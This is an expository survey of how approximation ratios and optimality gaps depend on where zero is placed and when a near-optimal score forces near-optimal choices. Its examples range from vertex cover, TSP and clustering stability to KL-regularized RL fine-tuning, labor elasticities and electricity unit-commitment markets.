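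Suppose someone likes X best and Z least, and is indifferent between Y for certain and a gamble with a 63% chance of X and a 37% chance of Z. If Z has utility 0 and X has utility 100, then Y has utility 63, which is 63% of the optimum. If Z has 900 and X has 1,000, then Y has 963, which is 96.3% of the optimum. If Z has −100 and X has 0, then Y has −37 and the ratio is undefined. All three scales describe the same preferences, so "63% of optimal utility" has no meaning until someone chooses where to put zero.

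Some problems have a natural zero. If the objective counts people served, zero means that nobody is served, and a probability of zero also has a fixed meaning. When the objective is money, zero has to be set at a meaningful baseline. An investor who starts with €1 million and gains €10,000, when a gain of €50,000 was possible, has made 20% of the best gain but has 96% of the best final wealth. The 20% figure is more informative if the investor could have just kept the million.

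Even with counts, one can choose to count successes or failures. Greedy serves 11 of the 12 people, which is 92% of the optimum. It leaves out one person, while the best pair leaves out nobody, so greedy has no finite ratio if the goal is to minimize the number left out.

*On Load Shedding in Complex Event Processing* (He, Barman and Naughton, 2013) studies software that watches a stream of events for patterns, for example to check whether hospital staff clean their hands before entering a patient's room. When memory runs short, the software must ignore some types of event. The paper treats this choice both as maximizing the utility of the patterns still detected and as minimizing the utility lost. The two versions have the same optimal solution but different guarantees. For the loss version, one algorithm loses at most twice the minimum if it may use up to twice the memory. Suppose the patterns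 are worth 100 in total. If the best choice loses 10, the algorithm keeps at least 80 of the achievable 90. If the best choice loses 60, the algorithm could lose everything and still meet its guarantee.

### Covers and independent sets

Vertex cover also has a 2-approximation that needs no linear programming, described in *An overview on polynomial approximation of NP-hard problems* (Paschos, 2007). The algorithm repeatedly picks an edge that shares no vertex with earlier picks until none remain, then outputs both ends of every picked edge. Any cover must contain at least one end of each picked edge, and these edges share no vertices, so the output is at most twice the minimum size.

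On a graph of 50 disjoint edges, this algorithm outputs all 100 vertices. The smallest cover has 50, so the guarantee holds. But the output is the largest possible cover, which can be found without an algorithm. *Differential approximation* (Ausiello and Paschos, 2005) points out that this happens whenever the picked edges touch every vertex.

The vertices outside a cover always form an independent set, since an edge between two of them would be uncovered. Minimizing the cover is therefore the same task as maximizing the independent set, whose size is 100 minus the size of the cover. The cover in this example includes all 100 vertices, so the independent set is empty, while the largest possible one has 50 vertices. This choice is within a factor of 2 of the optimum when measured by cover size, but achieves 0% of the optimum when measured by independent set size.

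The strength of the guarantee after the change of scale depends on the graph. If the largest independent set has 80 of the 100 vertices, the smallest cover has 20, so the algorithm's cover has at most 40 and leaves an independent set of at least 60, or 75% of the best. If the largest independent set has 60 vertices, the same calculation guarantees only 20, or a third of the best. If it has 50 or fewer, the calculation doesn't guarantee any. No fast algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the largest independent set on every graph, unless P = NP.

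Adding a constant can also create a guarantee where none existed. The traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Kühn, Osthus and Patel (2014), in *A domination algorithm for {0,1}-instances of the travelling salesman problem*, recall that for arbitrary distances, finding a tour within a constant factor of the shortest is NP-hard. Adding a large enough constant to every distance makes the triangle inequality hold, meaning that a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route. Christofides' algorithm then finds a tour at most 3/2 times as long as the shortest, measured in the new distances.

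Adding a large enough constant to every distance makes any set of distances satisfy the triangle inequality. Every tour has the same number of legs, so all tours become longer by the same amount and their ranking does not change. Suppose there are ten cities, the longest distance is 100 and the shortest tour is 50. After we add 100 to each distance, the shortest tour is 1,050, and Christofides' algorithm finds one of at most 1,575, or 1.5 times the shortest. In the original distances, that tour could be as long as 575, or 11.5 times the shortest.

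### Measuring from the worst solution

One response is to use a ratio that stays the same under such changes. Ausiello and Paschos survey the differential ratio:

(score − worst) / (best − worst),

where "worst" and "best" are the lowest and highest scores of any feasible solution. For a minimization problem, the two trade places, so the best solution still has a ratio of 1 and the worst a ratio of 0.

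| Sites opened | People served | Share of the optimum | Share after adding 100 | Differential ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| C and D | 11 | 92% | 99.1% | 0.8 |
| A and C | 10 | 83% | 98.2% | 0.6 |
| B and C | 10 | 83% | 98.2% | 0.6 |
| B and D | 8 | 67% | 96.4% | 0.2 |
| A and D | 7 | 58% | 95.5% | 0 |

Adding 100 does not change the differential ratio, and neither does changing the unit. The ratio is also the same for a cover and the corresponding independent set. In the graph of 50 disjoint edges, for example, the full cover and the empty independent set both have a ratio of 0. The ratio is also meaningful for von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If the scores in the table were utilities, a ratio of 0.8 would mean that the agent is indifferent between getting {C, D} for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best pair and a 20% chance of the worst.

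Ausiello and Paschos report a proof that no sensible measure based only on the obtained score and the best score can stay the same when scores are rescaled and shifted. For example, dividing every score by 5 and adding 9.6 turns a score of 7 into 11 and leaves the best score at 12. A measure that used only those two numbers and was unaffected by this change would have to rate 7 and 11 as equally good when the best score is 12. Avoiding this requires a third number, such as the worst score.

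The worst score can be as hard to find as the best. In the traveling salesman problem, finding it means finding the longest tour. The worst score also depends on options that nobody would take. If the health service could also open a site E that serves nobody, the worst pair would be {D, E}, with three people served. The differential ratio of {A, D} would then rise from 0 to 4/9, even though {A, D} would serve the same number of people as before.

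Graph coloring shows that measuring from the worst solution can give a high ratio to a solution far from optimal. The task is to color the vertices with as few colors as possible so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color, and the worst solution gives every vertex its own color. Ausiello and Paschos report a fast algorithm with a differential ratio of 289/360, or about 0.8. On a graph with 100 vertices that needs only 3 colors, the algorithm could use 22 and still meet this guarantee.

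The differential measure can also be too harsh. Ausiello and Paschos describe a minimization problem, built from a logical formula with n variables, in which every solution has size n or n + 1. Size n is possible exactly when the formula is satisfiable. An algorithm with any differential guarantee above 0 would therefore solve an NP-hard problem, even though with 100 variables the worst solution is at most 1% larger than the best.

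### Counting the solutions that an algorithm beats

Domination analysis, which Fred Glover and Abraham Punnen introduced in the 1990s, uses only the ranking of solutions. An algorithm's domination number on an instance is the number of feasible solutions that are no better than its output, including the output itself. Gutin and Yeo's *Domination Analysis of Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms and Problems* gives an example with five cities, where the twelve possible tours have lengths 3, 3, 5, 6, 6, 9, 9, 11, 11, 12, 14 and 15. If an algorithm returns a tour of length 6, its domination number is 9. Adding a constant to every tour length, or squaring every tour length, would not change the domination number.

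By this measure, greedy methods can fail completely. *Traveling Salesman Should not be Greedy* (Gutin, Yeo and Zverovich, 2001) proved that for every number of cities, two or more, there are distances for which the greedy algorithm returns the worst tour. The same is true of the nearest-neighbor method, which always goes next to the closest unvisited city.

Gutin and Yeo explain the mechanism with a simpler problem, which is to give each worker one job at the lowest total cost. An instance of their construction has these costs:

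| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Worker 2 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Worker 3 | 11 | 21 | 30 |

Greedy takes the smallest available entry each time. It starts with 10, which removes the first row and column, then takes 20, and has to finish with 30, for a total of 60. The other five assignments total 42, 43, 43, 52 and 52. Choosing an entry that is smaller by 1 at the first step forces greedy into the assignment with the largest total. Greedy's 63% guarantee still holds for choosing sites, where any k sites are feasible, so an early pick never makes another site unavailable.

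A constant-factor guarantee doesn't prevent this failure. The double-tree heuristic finds the shortest network that connects all the cities, walks around it using every link twice, and skips cities it has already visited. When distances satisfy the triangle inequality, its tour is at most twice as long as the shortest. Yet Gutin and Yeo report a proof that its domination number is 1, so it can return the one tour that is longer than all the others. Christofides' algorithm has a better ratio, 3/2, but a bound that Kühn and colleagues cite implies that on some ten-city instances its tour matches or beats at most 120 of the 181,440 possible tours.

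An algorithm can have a strong domination guarantee without having a constant-factor one. Kühn and colleagues describe a fast method that, for any distances, finds a tour at least as good as nearly half of all tours, even though no fast algorithm has a constant-factor guarantee for arbitrary distances. When every distance is 0 or 1, their own algorithm finds a tour at least as good as a fraction 1 − 6n^(−1/28) of all tours, where n is the number of cities. This bound approaches 1 as n grows, but it is above zero only when n exceeds about 6 × 10²¹. They prove a much stronger bound for instances in which neither distance is too rare.

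A tour that ranks ahead of 99.9% of 181,440 tours still leaves about 180 that may be far shorter. Rank is also a poor guide to typical performance. Gutin and Yeo discuss a method for assigning radio frequencies that has a larger domination number than the usual greedy algorithm but generally does worse in experiments.

### Objectives that can be negative

An agent's objective often subtracts costs from benefits, so the best available score can be negative or zero, and the usual definition of an approximation ratio doesn't work well in either case. If the best score is −10, a guarantee of half the best score requires at least −5, which no choice can reach. If the best score is 0, only an optimal choice meets the guarantee, whatever the ratio.

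This problem arises in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026), which considers how to choose a team of language-model agents for a task. The utility U of a team is the expected value of its work minus the cost of running its members. Extra agents can duplicate work or introduce errors, so a large team may have negative utility.

For submodular objectives that are never negative, double greedy achieves at least half of the optimum in expectation. It starts with two teams, one empty and one containing every agent. It considers the agents in turn, either adding each one to the first team or removing it from the second, so the two teams are the same by the end. It chooses between the two changes at random, with probabilities proportional to the gain from each, counting a loss as zero.

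To cover negative utilities, Eslami subtracts the lowest utility of any team, m, from every score. The guarantee becomes E[U] − m ≥ ½(U* − m), where U* is the best utility, or equivalently

E[U] ≥ ½U* + ½m.

Since m is the worst score, this is an expected differential ratio of at least 1/2. If the best team has utility 10 and the worst has −4, double greedy averages at least 3. If the worst has −30, the bound falls to −10, even if using no agents would give 0. Eslami acknowledges that the bound can be uninformative, and that finding m may mean searching all 2^n teams. However, double greedy doesn't need to know m. It uses only differences in utility, so subtracting m changes the guarantee but not the algorithm's decisions.

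Eslami also simulated 500 tasks with eight candidate agents, using a simpler rule that keeps adding the agent with the largest gain until that gain no longer exceeds the agent's cost. Neither the 63% guarantee nor the double-greedy bound applies to this rule, but the rule reached 99.5% of the best possible utility, with zero defined as the utility of running no agents. When Eslami added noise to the estimates of each team's value, the rule's utility fell much more slowly than the share of tasks on which it chose exactly the best team.

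## When does a near-optimal value force near-optimal behavior?

A guarantee forces an optimal choice if its ratio is above the second-best score divided by the best. In the four-site example, this margin condition requires a ratio above 11/12, or about 92%. A 95% guarantee would force the health service to open A and B, but the greedy algorithm's 75% guarantee does not.

The condition gets harder to meet as instances grow. If the best choice serves 10,000 people, another may serve 9,999, and only a ratio above 99.99% would rule it out. In the knapsack example with ten pairs of items, swapping one b item for its partner lowers the profit by 1 out of 2,095,114. The required ratio also depends on where zero is placed, so it is safer to state the condition using the optimality gap. A choice must be optimal if its gap is smaller than the difference between the best and second-best scores.

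For many purposes, it is enough to know that a choice lies within some distance r of an optimal one. A guarantee shows this if every feasible choice further away than r scores below what the guarantee requires. This doesn't help with the four sites, because the runner-up, {C, D}, is also the pair furthest from {A, B}. It helps when scores fall steadily with distance from the optimum, as they do when the objective is curved.

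### Curved objectives

Suppose the choices are points in space, such as hours of work or amounts of money. A smooth function f is μ-strongly concave, for some μ > 0, if for all feasible x and y

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x) · (y − x) − (μ/2)‖y − x‖².

The first two terms on the right estimate f(y) by following the slope at x in a straight line. The last term requires f to fall below that line by an amount that grows with the squared distance. Now let x be the best point, x*, of a convex feasible set. A small step from x* towards any other feasible point can't raise the score, so the slope term is zero or negative. Dropping it and rearranging gives

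‖y − x*‖² ≤ 2 · (f(x*) − f(y)) / μ.

For example, f(x) = 1 − (x − 1)² has its maximum of 1 at x = 1, and μ = 2. The optimality gap is (x − 1)², so a choice that loses 1% of the optimum can be 10% away from the best x. A guarantee of 1 − 1/e allows a gap of about 0.37, so x can deviate by 61%, anywhere from 0.39 to 1.61. The deviation is the square root of the gap, so halving the possible deviation requires cutting the permitted loss to a quarter. Adding 9 to every score leaves the curvature unchanged, but the same guarantee then allows a deviation of 192%.

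Linear objectives have no curvature, which is consistent with the wide range of power systems that Neumann and Brown found within 0.5% of the minimum cost. A linear objective with a single best corner does still lose score in proportion to the distance from that corner, though the loss may be very gradual. Torrico, Singh and Pokutta (2020), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Greedy Algorithm*, describe both cases with one inequality, which they call sharpness:

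f(x*) − f(x) ≥ (d/c)^(1/θ),

where d is the distance from x to the nearest optimal point. Strong concavity corresponds to θ = 1/2, and a linear loss to θ = 1.

They also define a version for choosing k items. Let S* be a best set, and suppose a set S lacks m of the items in S*. The condition requires that the gains from adding each missing item to S sum to at least (m/(kc))^(1/θ) · OPT. When it holds, greedy guarantees a ratio of 1 − (1 − θ/c)^(1/θ), which is 3/4 for c = 1 and θ = 1/2.

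A set very different from S* can be optimal even when this condition holds, although Torrico and colleagues interpret the condition as meaning that any such set scores much lower. Suppose every item is worth one point, whatever else is in the set. Each item of S* missing from S would then add a full point to S, so the condition holds with c = θ = 1, yet every set of k items is optimal. The condition concerns what the missing items would add to S, and S may already contain equally good items in their place. It can help explain why greedy scores well, as it did on their movie-recommendation and clustering data. Inferring anything about which set greedy picks would require a lower bound on f(S*) − f(S) itself.

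### How much do people respond to taxes?

Economists use elasticities to describe how people respond to prices. A price elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% change in price changes the quantity people choose by 0.5%. For labor supply, the relevant price is the wage after tax. Studies of tax reforms usually find that people with jobs barely change their hours, while comparisons between countries suggest a larger response. Chetty (2012), in *Bounds on Elasticities With Optimization Frictions*, shows that both findings could be right if people ignore small gains.

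Chetty starts from a standard model of what people would choose if nothing got in their way. People may then deviate from it for any reason, such as habit, inattention or the cost of changing jobs, as long as the average loss in utility is at most a share δ of their spending on the good. A quadratic approximation around the optimum gives

|log x − log x*| ≤ √(2εδ),

where x is average demand, x* is average optimal demand and ε is the elasticity that people would show without these frictions. This is the strong-concavity bound again, with ε in place of the curvature. The two are linked because a sharply curved utility function makes people reluctant to move. If people need a fixed dose of an essential medicine, for example, they buy it at almost any price, and even a small deviation would be costly.

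With ε = 1 and δ = 1%, demand can be about 14% above or below the optimum, which is enough to hide most of the response to a modest price change. If the price changes by 20% and the observed elasticity is 0.2, the true elasticity could be more than 2. If the price changes by 40%, the same observed elasticity means the true one is at most 0.85. Large price changes are more informative because they move the optimum further, so an agent who doesn't adjust loses more.

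The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 fits this pattern. Ignoring it would have cost everyone except top earners less than 2% of income a year, and studies found short-run responses only among top earners. Chetty also pooled fifteen estimates of how hours and taxable income respond to taxes. If people tolerate losses of 1%, a single elasticity between 0.28 and 0.54 is consistent with all fifteen. The smallest tolerance that reconciles them is 0.5%, which gives an elasticity of 0.33.

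For yes-or-no choices, such as whether to work, the bound is much tighter. With an elasticity of 1 and a tolerance of 1%, the share of people who work can differ from the optimal share by only about 1%, compared with 14% for hours. The margin condition explains the difference. Someone who would lose a fifth of their income by not working will work if they tolerate a loss of only 1%. Only people who are nearly indifferent could go either way, and there are few of them. For many US tax changes, ignoring the change when deciding whether to work would cost 5–10% of income, and studies do find that employment responds, with an average elasticity of 0.25.

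Chetty points out that the bounds are valid only if the standard model is correct apart from the frictions. They are informative only because the tolerated losses are small. In the version of the model with ε = 1, tolerating a loss of 37% of spending would allow demand anywhere from 37% to 212% of the optimum.

### When the gap is a distance

The expected reward of a randomized policy is linear in its probabilities, so it has no curvature. Developers who fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning often add some, in the form of a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The reference is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y, and let r(y) be the reward. The objective is

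J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where β > 0 is the weight of the penalty. KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, give a short proof that the optimality gap is then exactly proportional to a KL divergence.

1. Define π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where the constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.
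2. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log Z + β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)).
3. Substitute this into J. The reference policy cancels, leaving J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).
4. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are equal. So π* is the unique best policy, with J(π*) = β log Z.

Therefore

J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π‖π*).

This holds for every policy, whichever algorithm produced it, and adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change it. In a small test, Tang and colleagues trained a policy on responses drawn from the reference policy and tracked its KL divergence from π*. The usual penalized method didn't converge to π*, so its score must also have stayed below the optimum, by the identity.

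If β = 0.1 and the gap is 0.01, the KL divergence is 0.1. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two policies assign to any event differ by at most √(KL/2), which is about 0.22 here. So the policy's probability of giving any type of response is within about 22 percentage points of the optimal policy's.

When β is smaller, a policy with the same gap can differ more from the optimal policy. If β = 0.001, a gap of 0.01 corresponds to a KL divergence of 10, and Pinsker's inequality gives a bound above 1, which doesn't constrain a difference in probabilities. Suppose two responses have the same reward and the same reference probability, and all the others are far worse. The optimal policy gives each of the two about half the time. A policy that always gives the first has a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, from the optimal policy, and a gap of only 0.0007. As β approaches zero, so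 does the difference in objective value between policies that differ only in how they choose among equally rewarded responses.

A constant-factor guarantee with ratio α allows a gap of (1 − α) · J(π*), so the KL divergence can be as large as (1 − α) · J(π*)/β. If J(π*) = 1, β = 0.05 and α = 1 − 1/e, this is about 7.4. A policy that always gives the same response y has a KL divergence of −log π*(y), so the guarantee allows a policy that always gives a response the optimal policy gives about once in 1,600 times.

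Even a very small gap in score only loosely constrains how often a policy gives rare responses. If the optimal policy gives some response once in a billion times and another policy gives it once in a thousand, this difference alone adds about 0.013 to the KL divergence. With β = 0.1, this lowers the second policy's score by about 0.0013.

The identity extends to agents that act repeatedly. O'Donoghue (2022), in *On the connection between Bregman divergence and value*, proves it for discounted future rewards, with a bonus for randomness instead of a reference policy. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) covers a KL penalty over a fixed number of steps. In that setting, the gap is β times the expected sum of the per-step KL divergences between the policy's action probabilities and the optimal policy's. In both cases the expectation is over the states the policy itself visits. A state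 it reaches once in a million runs barely affects the gap, so a nearly optimal policy may act quite differently there from the optimal one.

### Instances with a clear answer

Most combinatorial problems have neither curvature nor a penalty that adds it. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee closeness to an optimal solution on every instance of an NP-hard problem, so researchers have looked for properties of instances that make such a guarantee possible.

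Blum (2011), in *Why Do We Want a Good Ratio Anyway?*, gives the example of grouping proteins by function. A biologist might represent the proteins as points, with similar sequences close together, and solve a k-median problem. This divides the points into k clusters, each with a center, to minimize the total distance from the points to their centers. But the biologist wants the correct groups, so a low total distance is useful only if it leads to them.

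In *Clustering under Approximation Stability*, Balcan, Blum and Gupta (2013) explicitly assume that a near-optimal objective value implies a nearly correct clustering. An instance has (c, ε)-approximation stability if every clustering whose objective value is at most c times the minimum disagrees with the correct "target" clustering on less than a fraction ε of the points. *Clustering Protein Sequences Given the Approximation Stability of the Min-Sum Objective Function* (2011) uses the same definition with a different objective, the total distance between points in the same cluster.

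For example, suppose six points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 100, 101 and 102, and the target clustering puts the first three in one cluster and the last three in another. Its k-median cost is 4, while every other way to form two clusters costs at least 102. Any algorithm that guarantees a cost within a factor of 25 of the minimum must therefore find the target. If the two groups were closer together, even a small factor might allow a wrong clustering.

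The assumption can be useful even when no known algorithm achieves the ratio c. Suppose many points were almost as close to another cluster's center as to their own. Moving them would barely raise the objective, producing a near-optimal clustering far from the target, which the assumption rules out. Most points must therefore be clearly closer to their own center, and an algorithm can look for this pattern directly. *Center-based Clustering under Perturbation Stability* (2010) describes the resulting theorem: if every clustering whose objective is at most 1 + α times the minimum is within δ of the target, a fast algorithm can find a clustering within O(δ/α) of the target. This works for k-median even when guaranteeing a factor of 1 + α is NP-hard. However, nobody can check the assumption directly on new data, because the target is still unknown.

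Yonatan Bilu and Nathan Linial studied a different condition in *Are stable instances easy?* (2009). An instance is γ-stable if its optimal solution remains the only optimum whenever each weight is multiplied by its own factor between 1 and γ. Real data contain errors, and a solution that small errors could overturn may not be worth finding. In *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*, Blum and Sharma (2025) teach both this condition and approximation stability as structures that real instances might have.

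The two conditions are related. Suppose a clustering instance has (c, ε)-approximation stability and its target is the optimal clustering. If we increase the distances by factors of up to c, the old optimum now costs at most c times the original minimum, and the new optimum costs no more than the old one. The new optimum's cost is no higher in the original distances, so it is also within c times the original minimum there and must be ε-close to the target. *On Euclidean k-Means Clustering with α-Center Proximity* (2018) attributes this result to Maria-Florina Balcan and Yingyu Liang.

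In Max-Cut, γ-stability limits how different a near-optimal cut can be from the optimal one. For any other cut, let a be the total weight of the edges that only the optimal cut separates, and b the total weight of those that only the other cut separates. Under γ-stability, the optimal cut must still have more weight than the other cut after we multiply the second group of weights by γ, so a > γb. The optimality gap, a − b, is therefore more than (1 − 1/γ) · a. With γ = 2, a is less than twice the gap, so a cut that scores 95% of the optimum must separate more than 90% of the weight that the optimal cut separates. At the Goemans–Williamson ratio of 0.878, this lower bound is about 75%.

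This closeness is in which edges are cut, and two cuts that are close in this sense can still put many vertices on different sides. If a single light edge connects a large group of vertices to the rest of the graph, switching the side of every vertex in the group changes only whether that edge is cut.

Finding the exact optimum of a stable Max-Cut instance is harder than finding a good cut. *Bilu-Linial Stable Instances of Max Cut and Minimum Multiway Cut* (2013) explains that very stable instances are almost bipartite, so Goemans and Williamson's algorithm cuts nearly every edge. Bilu and Linial's first exact algorithm needed the stability parameter γ to be at least proportional to n, the number of vertices. Later work lowered this to order √n, and the 2013 paper lowered it to order √(log n) · log log n.

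### When does greedy find the optimum?

*Stability and Recovery for Independence Systems* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Vondrak, 2017) extends stability to submodular objectives. A γ-perturbation of a monotone submodular function f is another such function whose value on every set S is between f(S) and γ · f(S). The gain from adding an item to a set can't fall, and it can rise by at most γ − 1 times the item's value on its own. An instance is γ-stable if its best set remains the unique optimum under every γ-perturbation.

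Greedy finds the optimum of every (p + 1)-stable instance if adding an item to a feasible set never requires removing more than p others. When any set of up to k items is feasible, p is 1, so 2-stability is enough. The proof for this case starts with a greedy solution S that differs from the optimum S*, and pairs each item of S outside S* with a different item of S* that greedy missed.

1. When greedy made such a pick, the missed item was available. So the pick gained at least as much as the missed item would have gained then, and, by submodularity, at least as much as the missed item would add to the finished set S.
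2. Summing over the pairs, these picks gained at least f(S*) − f(S) in total.
3. Now increase the value of each of these picks by the amount it gained when greedy chose it. This is a valid 2-perturbation. It raises the score of S to at least f(S*), while the score of S* stays the same because S* contains none of these picks.
4. S* is then no longer the unique optimum, which contradicts 2-stability. So greedy must have found S*.

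The four-site instance is far from 2-stable. Greedy picks C and D, which gain 8 and 3. Multiplying both gains by 12/11 makes {C, D} as valuable as {A, B}, so the instance isn't even 1.1-stable.

Greedy can require more stability than the inverse of its ratio. Suppose it must choose two sites, where P serves persons 1 and 2, Q serves 3 and 4, and R serves 1 and 3. All three tie for the first pick. If greedy picks R, it serves three of the four people, which is exactly its guaranteed 3/4. But {P, Q} remains the unique optimum under every perturbation with γ below 3/2, so stability of 4/3, the inverse of that ratio, isn't enough. For k items, Chatziafratis and colleagues show that greedy requires γ of at least 2 − 1/k. If perturbations could raise an item's gain without the separate limit, every algorithm with a ratio of 1/γ would find the optimum of every γ-stable instance, much as in the margin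 condition.

Torrico and colleagues object that 2-stability is a strong assumption when any k items are allowed. On such instances, picking the k items with the highest individual scores already gives the optimum, so the overlaps between items, which are usually the reason for using a submodular objective, hardly matter.

A good ratio doesn't guarantee that an algorithm finds a stable optimum. Chatziafratis and colleagues point out that one could write an algorithm with ratio α that avoids the optimum whenever another solution reaches α. It would keep its guarantee on every instance but find a stable optimum only when no other solution reached α. Conversely, asymmetric k-center has no fast algorithm with a constant ratio (unless P = NP), but a fast algorithm can solve every 2-stable instance exactly.

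### Algorithms whose output changes slowly

Some guarantees are about the output itself instead of its score. *Average Sensitivity of Graph Algorithms* (Varma and Yoshida, 2019) defines an algorithm's average sensitivity as how much its output changes, in Hamming distance, when one edge is removed from the graph, averaged over all edges. For randomized algorithms, the change is the smallest average Hamming distance over all ways of pairing the two output distributions. The paper gives approximation algorithms with low average sensitivity for spanning forests, minimum cuts and matchings. One of the paper's main ideas is that if an algorithm decides on each edge by looking only at the graph around it, removing a distant edge doesn't affect that decision.

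*Lipschitz Continuous Algorithms for Graph Problems* (Kumabe and Yoshida, 2022) considers changes in edge weights. The output of a Lipschitz continuous algorithm changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the weights. An exact shortest-path algorithm isn't Lipschitz continuous, because a tiny change in weights can make it switch between two routes of almost equal length. An algorithm can avoid this jump by choosing between such routes at random, with probabilities that shift gradually as the weights change. *Lipschitz Continuous Algorithms for Covering Problems* (2023) notes that Lipschitz continuity is usually harder to prove than low average sensitivity, because it has to hold for the worst change and for arbitrarily small ones. *Courcelle's Theorem for Lipschitz Continuity* (2025) lists later Lipschitz continuous algorithms for vertex cover, set cover and dividing the gains from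 cooperation between players.

Low sensitivity doesn't imply closeness to the optimum. A health service that always opens A and D has zero sensitivity, but it serves only 7 of the 12 people. Low sensitivity does let us predict an algorithm's behavior from its past behavior. If removing any one edge from any graph changes a deterministic algorithm's output in at most s positions, removing ten edges changes it in at most 10s.

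Guaranteeing a value very close to the optimum can make low sensitivity impossible. Yoshida and Zhang (2026), in *Sensitivity Lower Bounds via Locally Testable Codes*, prove this for maximum coverage, the general form of the site-selection problem. If an algorithm guarantees a ratio close enough to 1, removing one element from some instances must change a constant fraction of its k chosen sets. The required ratio is above 95% for k = 10 and higher for larger k, so the theorem doesn't apply to the greedy algorithm's 63% guarantee.

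The proof uses instances where a near-optimal score forces near-optimal behavior. It starts from an error-correcting code with a quick test for errors, in which the share of failed checks is at least proportional to the distance from the nearest codeword. Any string that passes nearly all the checks must therefore be close to a codeword. Yoshida and Zhang turn each message into an optimization problem that only its codeword solves perfectly. Changing one symbol of the message changes few of the checks but moves the perfect solution a long way. An algorithm could give the same output for two such messages and lose little on either, but it can't do this across all messages and still score well on each. So its outputs must be far apart for some pair of neighboring problems.

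*Sensitivity and Locality Lower Bounds via Low-Soundness Label Cover* (2026) proves similar limits for set cover and for dominating set, the problem of choosing vertices so that every other vertex is next to one of them.

### Keeping a good set as new options arrive

*Consistent Submodular Maximization* (Dütting et al., 2024) studies a related problem in which items arrive one at a time. The algorithm must always hold a good set of at most k items, and it can make only a constant number of changes after each arrival. Rerunning the greedy algorithm from scratch could break this limit by replacing most of the set.

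Suppose there are 200 sites that each serve a different person, and a health service can open 100. After it opens 100, a new site becomes available that serves the same 100 people. The best response is to open the new site and 99 of the unopened ones, which serves 199 people. If the service can make at most ten changes (five sites closed and five opened), it can serve at most 104. *Consistent Submodular Maximization* proves that no deterministic algorithm limited to any constant number of changes can guarantee more than half of the optimum.

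Randomness helps if the arrivals don't depend on the algorithm's random choices. If the service had chosen its 100 sites at random, and a new site served some fixed group of 100 people, the old sites would typically already serve only about half of that group. The service could then replace one old site with the new one and serve about 150 people. *The Cost of Consistency* (2024) reduces the general problem to choosing a set that will still be good after unknown items join it. The paper gives a fast randomized algorithm that guarantees 51% of the optimum, and shows that no algorithm can guarantee more than 2/3.

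Fu, Zhang and Tao (2026), in *A Sharp Barrier of Consistent Submodular Maximization*, found that the best possible approximation ratio for consistent algorithms that evaluate the objective only polynomially many times per arrival is exactly 2 − √2, or about 58.6%. Their algorithm keeps the first few greedy picks and chooses the rest at random from the next ones, so that no single arrival is likely to make most of the set redundant. To prove that no algorithm can do better, they hide a useful set among the early items. An algorithm would need exponentially many evaluations to find it before the last item arrives, and by then it would have to change a constant fraction of its own set.

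The best possible guarantee falls below greedy's usual 63% only when changes and evaluations are both limited. A fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to 63% if changes are unlimited, and the best possible guarantee is 2/3 if only changes are limited. For coverage objectives, such as the number of people served, Fu and colleagues show that a fast algorithm can still get arbitrarily close to 63% with a constant number of changes.

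*A General Framework for Dynamic Consistent Submodular Maximization* (Dütting, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) allows items to disappear as well as arrive. Its algorithm guarantees a ratio of 1/2 − O(ε) with O(1/ε²) changes per step. In all of these results, the limit on changes applies to each step separately. A service that can close five sites and open five after each arrival could replace all 100 sites within twenty arrivals.

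## What is lost when auctions, elections and power markets approximate an exact rule?

People sometimes adopt an optimization rule because exact optimality guarantees some other property they want. For example, one well-known kind of auction gives bidders no reason to lie if the auctioneer finds the best allocation. A substitute that comes within 1% of the best score may lack such a property altogether. In electricity markets, even a substitute very close to the optimum can make a large difference to the people involved.

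### Who earns money in a near-optimal power market?

In many US power markets, generator owners tell a system operator their costs and technical limits. The operator decides which generators to run in each hour of the next day, and how much each should produce, to meet demand at the lowest total cost. This problem, known as unit commitment, is NP-hard, and the operator has only a few hours to solve it. *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* gives 0.1% and 0.001% as typical optimality gaps in practice, and describes the choice among schedules within such gaps as random.

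Sioshansi, Oren and O'Neill, in *Three-Part Auctions versus Self-Commitment in Day-ahead Electricity Markets*, explain that many different schedules cost almost the same as the optimal one. This was harmless when one regulated company owned all the generators, but in a market with many owners, the choice among these schedules affects who makes a profit.

Oren, Svoboda and Johnson (1997), in *Volatility of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets*, ran simulations based on the scheduling software of Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility. Schedules with negligible differences in total cost gave individual generators significantly different profits, and generators that often set the market price suffered most. The same researchers published a journal article that year with a case study of 17 generators over one week.

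Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren repeated the comparison in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, using 276 generators and their owners' actual offers in the New England market. By then, computers could solve a simplified version of the problem exactly, and the optimal schedule cost $8.07 million for the day. Lagrangian relaxation, an older method, puts a price on unmet demand, works out each generator's best response separately and then repairs the combined schedule. With different settings, it produced eleven schedules that cost between 0.5% and 1.8% more than the optimum. In each, at least 109 generators earned a different profit than under the optimal schedule.

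A generator's profit can change even if its output doesn't. The operator pays all generators the same hourly price, based on the cost of producing one more unit of electricity with the generators that are on. In one hour, the price under each of the eleven schedules was more than $45 per megawatt-hour higher than under the optimal schedule. One generator produced the same amount in most of these schedules as in the optimal one, but the higher price turned its loss of $2,387 into an average gain of $479.

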